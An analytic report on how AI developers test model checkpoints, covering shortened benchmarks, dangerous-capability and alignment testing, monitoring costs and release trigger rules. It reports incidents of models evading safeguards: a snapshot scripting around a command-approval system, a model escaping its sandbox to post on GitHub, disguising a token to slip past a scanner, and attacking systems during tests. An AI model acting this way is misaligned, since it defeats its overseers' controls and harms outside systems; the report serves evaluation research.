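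The adaptive method also largely avoids faulty questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions in the sets of 100 it chose from MMLU, compared with 0.75 in random sets. The method can also vary the number of questions. For one model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, about 20 questions were enough early in training, but more than 80 were needed midway through to reach the same precision.

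For a leading developer, the method's weak point is its reference models. If none of them could answer certain questions, the method assigns all those questions the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than every reference model soon reaches these questions, and the test can no longer measure its ability precisely. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the question values regularly. A developer could do this with results from its own earlier models, but it would have to run the complete test on them.

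Changing the method partway through a training run would also make earlier and later scores on the curve impossible to compare directly. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) needed only 41 of 5,600 HellaSwag questions to come close to the ability estimate from the whole set. But ability and percentage correct are different scales. When they ranked more than 3,000 models by ability instead of percentage correct, between 23% and 31% of the models moved by more than ten places.

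More recent work supports the use of adaptive tests mainly for models that differ clearly. The method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses fewer questions on models that are far apart and more on models that are close. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly always close, so the method shortens their tests the least. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark. They write that close models may need almost the full test, and that randomly chosen questions can remain competitive when new models are much stronger than old ones. When the shortened test can't separate two models, they recommend leaving the comparison unresolved. During training, a developer can usually do that and wait for the next few checkpoints.

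### Predicting a large model from small ones

A developer can also save money by testing small models and predicting the scores of a large one before training it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, do this in two stages. They first use small training runs to predict the large model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They then convert the loss *L* into an average error rate on a set of tasks:

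average error = *ε* − *k* × e^(−*γL*)

The three constants *ε*, *k* and *γ* also come from the small runs. In this way, Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation needed to train the model.

The result from Gadre and colleagues does not cover abilities that appear only in larger models, because they chose tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters already scored ten points above chance. They also found that scores on single tasks, which developers often care about, were hard to predict.

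Noise also limits the accuracy of such predictions. If the large model's score moves by a point between its last checkpoints, a prediction within half a point is partly luck. When Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, the errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where that model's scores were noisier.

Small models often fail hard tasks completely, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. Heineman and colleagues instead measured how much probability a model gives to the text of the correct answer, in *bits per byte*. This test is also quick because the model doesn't have to write an answer. On a set of mathematics problems, they used models with 150 million parameters to predict how models with 1 billion would rank. Counting correct answers gave the right order for 51% of pairs, about the same as chance, while bits per byte gave the right order for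 90%.

Across all 30 tasks the improvement was smaller, from 77.0% to 83.7%, and on some tasks the new measure made predictions of exact scores much worse. The measure also doesn't show that a model can solve a problem by itself, since a model may assign the correct answer a fair probability and still produce a different one. It is a poor substitute for testing the finished model, although it works well for choosing training data.

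### Agent tasks and tests that train models

Developers can shorten agent tests much less than fixed question sets. Hugging Face puts the possible reduction at a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agent tests, compared with 100 to 200 for fixed question sets. Ndzomga cut agent tests by 44–70% by keeping tasks of medium difficulty, which is a slightly smaller reduction, by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3.

Agent benchmarks have little to remove, because they often contain only dozens or hundreds of tasks. Each task is a long run that can't itself be shortened. One of the benchmarks that Ndzomga studied, a set of 50 software problems, shrinks to 21. For an agent that solves half of such tasks, the standard error on 21 of them is 11 percentage points. Success on one task also only weakly predicts success on another. The average correlation between two tasks in the same benchmark ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, so a small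 selection is less representative of the rest.

Agent scores also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its memory. When Ndzomga predicted results for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection methods explained only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% when the earlier results included the same scaffolds. The predictions still ranked about nine out of ten pairs of agents correctly.

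Ndzomga's method keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Finding these tasks requires five to ten complete runs. A developer could use earlier checkpoints for this, but the selection would soon be out of date, because a task that half of the early checkpoints solved may be easy for all the later ones. Ndzomga recommends a new full run after any large jump in capability. The method also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and one science benchmark had only four such tasks out of 65.

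When a test requires training each model first, asking fewer questions saves almost no compute, because the number of training runs stays the same. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, so that no model had an advantage from having seen similar questions. This produced 1,464 trained models. They tried three learning rates for each and kept the best result, which took 4,392 training runs in total. Doing the same for all the Pythia checkpoints would take more than 177,000 runs.

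A developer can look for a cheaper measurement that predicts the expensive one. Zhang and colleagues found that, for models without instruction training, how well a model predicted text before extra training was a good guide to its ranking afterwards. Their 24 benchmarks also agreed much more closely after the extra training, so a developer might need only a few of them. For tests of AI research, the usual way to cut costs is to measure less. For example, OpenAI's cheaper version of PaperBench doesn't run the agent's code, so it can't show whether the replication works.

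### Rankings and rare behaviour

Most of these methods count as successful if the short test puts models in the same order as the long one, or gives nearly the same average score. Neither result is informative about rare behavior. Suppose a checkpoint gives a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. A test with 100 such prompts has a 90% chance of missing this. A test with 14,000 would almost certainly find it, even though both tests could rank the checkpoints in the same order overall.

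Choosing questions for their information makes the problem worse. If nearly all models refuse a dangerous request, *p* is close to 0 or 1 and the formula gives an information value near zero. At a refusal rate of 99.9%, a question has about 1/250 of the information of one that splits models evenly, assuming equal discrimination, so an adaptive test would hardly ever select it. Ndzomga's filter similarly removes capability tasks that earlier agents could almost never do. In a test for dangerous abilities, a first success on one of those tasks may be the most important result. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the filter for claims about absolute capability.

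Ling and colleagues mention adaptive methods that direct more tests towards rare failures. But most adaptive methods need questions of known difficulty. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that such questions may not exist for new benchmarks or for safety-critical tasks, where a tester also needs broad coverage.

Predicting misbehaviour from weaker models has worked only moderately well so far. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports a test of how well three forecasters could predict misalignment from a model's training data. Given one case where misalignment occurred and one where it didn't, the forecasters assigned the higher risk to the right case 57–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 72–76% when they could also see how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data.

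## Testing checkpoints for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour

Forecasts of misbehaviour are still too unreliable to replace tests, so developers have to test a checkpoint itself to find out whether it is dangerous. They test for *dangerous capabilities*, meaning harmful things the model could do if asked, such as helping to make a biological weapon. They also test for *misbehaviour*, meaning things the model does without permission, such as getting round a restriction to finish a task.

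### Why developers test before training ends

A test of the final model can reveal an ability, but testing several checkpoints also shows when in training it grew. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, became better at controlling the wording of its own reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Earlier models had not shown the same growth. OpenAI considers the ability undesirable because its monitoring systems check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

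Tests with human participants are slow, so they have to start before the final checkpoint is ready. A developer that waited would have to delay the release or go ahead without the results.

A model can also do harm before its release, because the developer's own staff use it. Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Fable 5.1 and found that a near-final snapshot had written a script in response to an outage of the system that approves its commands. The script would run any command added to a text file, so that the snapshot could work around future outages, and the snapshot saved the method for later use. Anthropic saw models work around safety systems in this way in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

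Testing can itself cause harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how AI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the incident changed how OpenAI trained and tested the model.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that external release is no longer the important barrier. This seems right for misbehaviour, since a model with tools and network access can cause damage before release. Release still matters a great deal for misuse, because it gives far more people access to the model, some of whom want to do harm.

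### How Anthropic combines results from several checkpoints

During training, Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model for catastrophic risks. It then judges the model's risk level from the release candidate's capabilities and the trend leading up to it.

The trend across checkpoints can change what a result means. Suppose the threshold for concern is 50 and the release candidate scores 44. If the previous three checkpoints scored 43, 44 and 43, the model is probably safely below the threshold. If they scored 20, 28 and 36, a little more training could push the score past 50, and the developer should prepare stronger safeguards before the next update.

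Helpful-only versions can be tested on tasks that the release candidate refuses. In Anthropic's test of simulated influence campaigns, the fully trained versions of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 both refused to take part. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, compared with 23.5 and 26 for the helpful-only version of Opus 5. The Mythos scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's maximum and Claude simulated the campaigns' targets.

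A helpful-only version could still *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it can. Anthropic looked for this in 500 randomly chosen transcripts of the helpful-only version taking automated biology tests. A grading model scored every transcript 1 or lower out of 10 for signs of sandbagging.

A developer that finds a problem during training may not be able to fix it in the same model. Early in the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff noticed that some computer-use tasks presented a login screen without giving the model a password, which rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then built a test from tasks without this fault. Every production Claude model it tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to obtain login details in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways of breaking into the system.

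An audit showed that about half of the computer-use training environments either encouraged such cheating or made it possible. Anthropic removed them from future training runs, which helps later models more than Mythos 5.1. It had checked new environments before training, but with older models that were too weak to find some of the loopholes. It also hadn't rechecked the older environments after improving its methods. A developer that reuses training tasks should therefore test them again with each stronger model, which adds to the cost of evaluation even though the tasks themselves aren't evaluations.

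### What "representative" has to carry

Anthropic tested more than one checkpoint of Mythos 5.1 for biological and chemical risks. It distinguishes help with known weapons (CB-1) from the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones (CB-2).

| Test | Risk it addresses | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming and a planning exercise with biologists | Known and new weapons | Generally an earlier helpful-only one |
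| Three automated tests: planning how to obtain a virus, virology questions, evading DNA screening | Known weapons | Earlier helpful-only one for several scores |
| Two automated tests: designing RNA sequences, predicting whether virus shells will assemble | New weapons | Final one |

The choice of checkpoint made little practical difference for known weapons, because Anthropic already treats the model as if it had crossed the known-weapons threshold and applies the corresponding protections.

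The choice matters more for new weapons. On the RNA task, the final version predicted better than at least 90% of the 57 people who had taken the test, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the top performers in the US labour market. It also exceeded Anthropic's benchmark on the virus-shell task. Anthropic still decided that the model falls short of CB-2, mainly because of weaknesses that experts saw during human-run tests. The model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported the literature and gave unreliable technical estimates.

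The favourable part of the evidence therefore comes largely from the earlier helpful-only checkpoint. By calling that checkpoint "representative", Anthropic assumes that the final model has the same weaknesses to roughly the same degree. If the weaknesses are worse in the helpful-only version, as Anthropic suspects, the experts underestimated the final model, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Anthropic has seen similar weaknesses in the final model and says the difference only modestly reduces its confidence.

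Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic saw modest gains across the tests as a whole. The human and automated tests may measure different skills, though the difference between checkpoints could also explain the disagreement.

A developer can check whether one checkpoint is representative of another with fairly little extra testing, by running the same automated test on both. The RNA task allows two hours of tool use per attempt, and Anthropic made eight attempts with each model, so testing a second checkpoint would take at most 16 hours of tool use. Matching scores would be evidence that the checkpoint is representative, at least for that skill. Someone judging the evidence should also ask how much training came between the checkpoints and what it was meant to change.

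Before releasing its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests and external red teaming on a near-final checkpoint, then continued post-training. According to the o1 system card, the later changes made the model better at following instructions and formats, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. OpenAI ran other safety tests on the release version.

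This result was carried over, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so because the base model stayed the same. But better instruction-following can affect a capability test. An agent that keeps formatting its commands wrongly will fail tasks it could otherwise do, and may pass them once further training fixes the formatting. The argument is therefore stronger for knowledge tests than for agent tasks.

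Apollo Research tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, that version falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A small change in training could easily alter such a low rate, so the result is weaker evidence about the release version than a large difference in knowledge would be.

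### Failures that appeared only in internal use

Developers can test a checkpoint thoroughly and still miss failures that appear once people use it for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one such case. The model was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access, monitored what the model did, and soon saw failures that its existing tests hadn't captured.

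In one case, OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, then submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

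Earlier models had stopped attempting the submission when the sandbox blocked them. A test that ended after half an hour would probably have shown the new model behaving just as well. Developers therefore need longer tests for models that work longer, and the cost of an agent test can rise much faster than its number of steps.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two parts, disguised them and put them back together when its program ran. OpenAI points out that individual steps can look acceptable even when the whole sequence isn't, so a test or monitor that judges one action at a time can miss the misbehaviour.

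OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

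The replay is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the failures it knew about, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. For those, OpenAI relies on limited, monitored use as a further stage of testing. This can reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for, but by then the model may already have acted on real systems, as it did with the GitHub submission.

### Tests that can hold up training and internal use

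OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026. Axios reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at this level can, for example, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

OpenAI had only preliminary results at that point, but it introduced stricter security for Astra's further development while testing continued. It confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level. If OpenAI had waited for firm results, staff would have worked with the model under the older controls for more than three weeks longer.

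OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company now requires stronger evidence throughout training that its models are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend and accept human oversight. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it secured its systems. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs and tests to gather evidence about the model's behaviour, and restarted the large run on 28 August.

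OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that Astra models must pass before staff can use them. Under rules it described in September, a new model then goes through a period of restricted use before it becomes more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

Under these rules, staff can't use a checkpoint until it passes its tests, so a late result holds up everyone who wants to work with it, whereas a late result from a test that only informs the release decision delays one product. If the rules apply to every new checkpoint that staff want to use, a team that wants one each week needs 52 rounds of tests a year. This gives the developer a strong incentive to keep the tests short, but the long-running model would probably have passed short tests.

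### Monitoring as a separate cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's use takes roughly 20% as much computation as the use itself. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computation. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff receive an urgent alert and are expected to stop the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

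Monitoring costs are separate from evaluation costs. Developers evaluate a model by setting it tasks and measuring how it does, and monitor it by watching what it is already doing in training, research or office work. Evaluation costs depend mainly on the number of versions and tests, while monitoring costs grow with use. A checkpoint that hundreds of employees use every day can therefore be expensive to monitor even if nobody tests it again.

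A planner needs to budget for both, and the two overlap when evaluations are themselves monitored. OpenAI requires this for all evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost, an agent test that costs $8,708 to run would need about $1,740 of monitoring, or $209,000 for 120 versions. These estimates are rough because OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between workloads, and the price of computation may not match what a developer pays internally.

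### When many checkpoints take the same test

If a developer runs the same alignment tests throughout training, uses the results to adjust the training, and stops and releases the model once a checkpoint passes, the released model is certain to pass those tests. Passing is therefore much weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

A bad model could pass the tests if it has learned to behave well only in the tested situations and similar ones, or if it recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

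When a developer tests several checkpoints, there can be a large chance that at least one passes by luck alone. Suppose that ten checkpoints each misbehave in 10% of situations, and that a checkpoint passes only if it behaves well in all 20 randomly chosen scenarios. Each checkpoint passes with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰, or about 73%. The developer can reduce the risk of accepting a lucky checkpoint by testing the chosen one on 20 new scenarios.

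| Procedure | Chance that a faulty checkpoint is approved |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint takes one test | 12% |
| Ten checkpoints take the test, and any that passes is acceptable | 73% |
| One of those that pass takes a fresh test, once | 9% |
| Each of those that pass takes a fresh test until one passes | 14% |

As the last row shows, a held-out test loses value if the developer responds to a failure by trying the next checkpoint, because the developer is then using that test for selection too.

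The example assumes that the checkpoints pass or fail independently. Checkpoints from the same training run are usually alike and tend to fail together, so the real chance of one passing by luck should be lower than 73%. Adjusting the training in response to the results can be a bigger problem than luck. If the model learns to handle the 20 scenarios perfectly but still misbehaves in 10% of other situations, it will pass every time. A test with 20 new scenarios would catch it 88% of the time, if they are different enough from the old ones.

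Developers can reply that they keep tests and training apart. Anthropic says that, except where marked, none of the alignment tests for Mythos 5.1 used the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenarios as its training. Many of the tests also covered behaviour that the training didn't directly target.

OpenAI also built two tests after Astra had finished training. One began just after a safety reviewer had blocked a command. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The other presented obstacles such as access errors, which Sol improperly worked around in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Because OpenAI could not have trained Astra on these tests, the results are better evidence of a real improvement than scores on tests it had used all along. But if OpenAI adjusts the next model in response to the results, it will need new tests for that model, which adds to the one-off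 costs.

Another defence is an audit that adapts to the model. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, an investigator model runs about 4,100 sessions with each model. It can change its approach, restart a conversation or supply different tools, so the tested model can't pass by learning fixed answers. This makes selection harder, but a developer could still keep adjusting the training until the investigator stopped finding problems.

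Testing many checkpoints can also help expose a deceptive model. The model would have to hide its tendencies at every checkpoint, including early ones when it was less skilled at doing so, and would probably fail at least once. This approach works only if the developer keeps the results of failed tests and treats them as evidence about the checkpoint it releases. It works less well for a tendency that first appears late in training.

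Outside testers can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planted vulnerable targets next to difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. At its highest level of reasoning, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. There, Astra went beyond its task and attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, so the absence of attacks in OpenAI's test didn't extend to a similar situation. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave differently on real systems.

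A test is less useful when the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of those rates and the limited time for testing, Apollo didn't regard the low rate of misbehaviour it observed as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic found signs of this in the internal activity of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1.

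The selection problem is smaller for dangerous capabilities, as long as the developer isn't training the model to score badly on those tests. The developer can also use the highest score from any checkpoint as its estimate, so a lucky low score matters much less. For misbehaviour, it can record how many checkpoints it tested, how many failed and what it changed before one passed. Anyone judging the tests needs this record because a pass on the first attempt is much stronger evidence than a pass on the tenth.

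## Deciding how much testing a new release needs

No developer repeats its whole testing programme for every release, so each needs a *trigger rule* for deciding which changes to a model require new testing. The rule has to set how big a change must be to require testing, which earlier model the change is measured from, and what the developer must do when a change is big enough. When releases are frequent, the choice of earlier model can matter more than the size of the change.

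### Rules based on computing power and elapsed time

The first trigger rules used *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times the old model's.

Companies chose different increases in compute as the trigger for new tests. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase. OpenAI's first framework, from that December, called for new tests after a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after a sixfold increase. Presumably nobody had much evidence about how quickly dangerous abilities grow with compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval for testing, because further training and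 better prompting can improve a model without much extra compute.

Anthropic soon found three months too short. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, and says the delay gave its teams time to get better results from the model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. According to the changelog in its current policy, the shorter interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". Anthropic's experience suggests that testing more often can make each round of tests worse.

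Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. A model met this standard if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Any other model needed no further testing unless the officer in charge of the policy decided otherwise.

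Suppose a developer releases a model every ten weeks, each with 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before. The sixth release is the first to pass the fourfold threshold (1.3⁵ is 3.7 and 1.3⁶ is 4.8), and it comes more than a year after the last full assessment. The six-month limit requires a new assessment before the third release, so it would have triggered nearly all the full assessments for a developer with frequent, modest releases.

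Anthropic used the calendar as a crude substitute because it could not measure how much fine-tuning and better prompting had improved a model, and such improvements were becoming more important. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) observes that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training", which lets the company release better models more often. Anthropic dropped both conditions when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

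### The rules that replaced them

The newer rules depend on the developer's judgement. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

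| Framework | What triggers the rule | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public release of a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed | Publishes an analysis of the new model's risks |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks existing safeguards don't address | Runs automated tests, then deeper ones if its safety advisers want them |
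| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Release of an updated model, or reason to believe that a model's risks "may have materially changed" | May run "lighter-touch" tests to see whether it needs to do more |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | A later version of a model with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Carries out a further risk assessment |

None of these rules includes a number, so outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has followed its own. The old fourfold rule was also imprecise, but critics could ask whether a model had reached the fourfold threshold.

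Anthropic has replaced a rule that triggered tests with one that triggers a published analysis. It has also changed which models it compares a new model with. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it used those in the latest Risk Report, which stays fixed for three to six months. Under version 3.4, it uses every model whose risks it has analysed in public, including in a system card.

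The difference matters when improvements come in small steps. Suppose the best model in the latest Risk Report scores 100, a gain of 10 points counts as significant, and the next three releases score 104, 108 and 112. Under version 3.0 the third release requires an analysis because it is 12 points above the model in the report. Under version 3.4 it doesn't, because it is only 4 points above the second release, whose system card already discussed its risks.

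Anthropic publishes a system card with every release and a Risk Report at least every six months, so some analysis of the third model would appear anyway. But neither document has to include new tests with human participants, and the rule no longer requires anyone to add up the small steps between models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI can't know that an increase is unexpectedly large without some testing, so the rule works only if the company runs at least a few cheap tests on each of these models.

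OpenAI first runs automated tests on a covered model, with warning levels set in advance. If the scores stay below those levels, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group can decide that nothing more is necessary. Otherwise the group can ask for "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies.

A model's test results can sometimes cover versions made from it. If a model was below OpenAI's High threshold, a version that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from it normally needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe it has become much more capable.

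OpenAI has also changed which fine-tuned versions it builds for testing. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), it promised to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Under the 2025 framework, the testing methods depend on how much access people will have to the model, with fine-tuning given as an example for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy that it had updated the framework. The narrower test is reasonable for a model that outsiders can't fine-tune, but it would understate the danger if someone stole the weights.

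Both companies also let safeguards replace some tests. OpenAI's rule leaves out thresholds whose risks are addressed by an existing safeguards report. Anthropic assumes, as it did with Mythos 5.1, that its recent models can help with known biological weapons, and spends less effort testing whether they can. A developer can save a lot of expert time by assuming the worst, provided it has suitable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company assumed the worst about Astra's hacking abilities after only a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

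### What the law requires

Voluntary frameworks came before the law and helped to shape it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes them as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

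The Act doesn't define how large a modification has to be to count as substantial. Each large developer sets its own rule for deciding, which the Act requires it to publish in its framework and follow. OpenAI's framework under the Act, the Frontier Governance Framework, doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". Its closest equivalent is a list of trigger points for lighter tests.

The Act also leaves the choice of tests to the developer. If a company's framework allows automated tests alone for a certain kind of model, the company can meet the reporting requirement by summarising the results of those tests. Readers of a transparency report therefore have to check how the developer tested the model as well as what the developer concluded.

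The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most advanced models send regulators a Model Report that explains why they consider each model's risks acceptable. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". OpenAI's framework gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. When the developer makes the change deliberately, the Code requires it to update the report before releasing the changed model.

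OpenAI's second example matters for planning because a developer may need a new assessment even if it hasn't changed the weights, for instance after connecting the model to more powerful tools.

The Code also has a time limit. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions. OpenAI lists three:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
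- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

A developer with frequent releases could often use the second exception. Doing so probably does little harm if the more capable model arrives on time, because that model needs its own report.

The third exception comes closest to the idea of a capability frontier. To use it, a developer picks a reference model that has gone through a full assessment. The new model must not raise materially different risks, and the developer must not know of any difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards that would make it more dangerous. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-touch benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

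The reference model must have had a full assessment, so a developer can't justify a long chain of releases by comparing each one only with its lightly tested predecessor. In the example with scores of 104, 108 and 112, the developer would have to compare the third release with the model that scored 100. The main weakness is that this comparison would miss a dangerous improvement that the benchmarks don't measure.

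### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks on Claude Opus 5, which it released on 24 July 2026. It held no expert red teaming sessions or uplift trials because it judged that Opus 5 did not push the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos 5.

Most of the automated results gave little reason to think that Opus 5 was the weaker model:

| Test | Runs or benchmarks | Result |
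|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Not stated | 0.59 for Opus 5, 0.56 for Mythos 5 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | 8 runs of each model | Opus 5 modestly better |
| The same task, with eight graded earlier attempts to learn from | 8 runs of each | Opus 5 slightly worse on all measures but one |
| Predicting whether virus shells will assemble | 8 runs of each in five conditions | Opus 5 equal or better |
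| Anthropic's index of general capability | 40 benchmarks for Opus 5, 67 for Mythos 5 | 162.1 for Opus 5, 161.3 for Mythos 5 |

The difference on the virology questions means little, because the order of the two models reversed when Anthropic updated the test. The index scores are also too close to distinguish the models. But a tie doesn't show that Opus 5 is below the frontier, and Anthropic acknowledges that it also relied on other evidence.

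This evidence came from a small set of experiments in which a model ran a protein-design project alone for 24 hours with a $10,000 budget. It had to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 tried once and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. In one run it gave up on distinguishing the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours.

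Three runs are very few. If both models were equally likely to finish and exactly one run succeeded, it would be the Mythos run one time in three. Anthropic's case is stronger than that figure suggests, because in both failed runs Opus kept building and debugging elaborate checks instead of producing designs. Anthropic saw Opus run out of time on other tasks for the same reason. The RNA test with earlier attempts to learn from, which also rewards a model for improving its work over many hours, supports the same conclusion.

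The choice of snapshot is a bigger problem. For each automated biology test, Anthropic reported the highest score from any of several snapshots, including a helpful-only version, so that it wouldn't underestimate the model. But in the protein experiments it used only an early snapshot and treated that snapshot's failure as evidence about the finished model. Excessive checking is a working habit that later training could plausibly reduce without teaching the model any biology.

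The model also worked alone in the protein experiments, whereas CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model's help. A biologist who noticed that the model had spent three hours on checks could have told it to move on. An uplift trial would have shown how much such guidance helps, but Anthropic had decided not to run one.

The evidence would have been much stronger with eight runs of each finished model at the same effort setting. Those runs would have shown whether the gap between the models was real, though they still wouldn't have measured what a team could do. They would have cost at most $160,000 if every run spent its whole budget, and could have finished in a day or two on enough machines.

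Less than six weeks later, Anthropic did have human experts test Mythos 5.1, and it decided that the model fell short of CB-2 mainly because of the weaknesses they saw. Both models had exceeded Anthropic's benchmarks on the same two automated tests for new weapons, but no panel of experts had looked for similar weaknesses in Opus 5.

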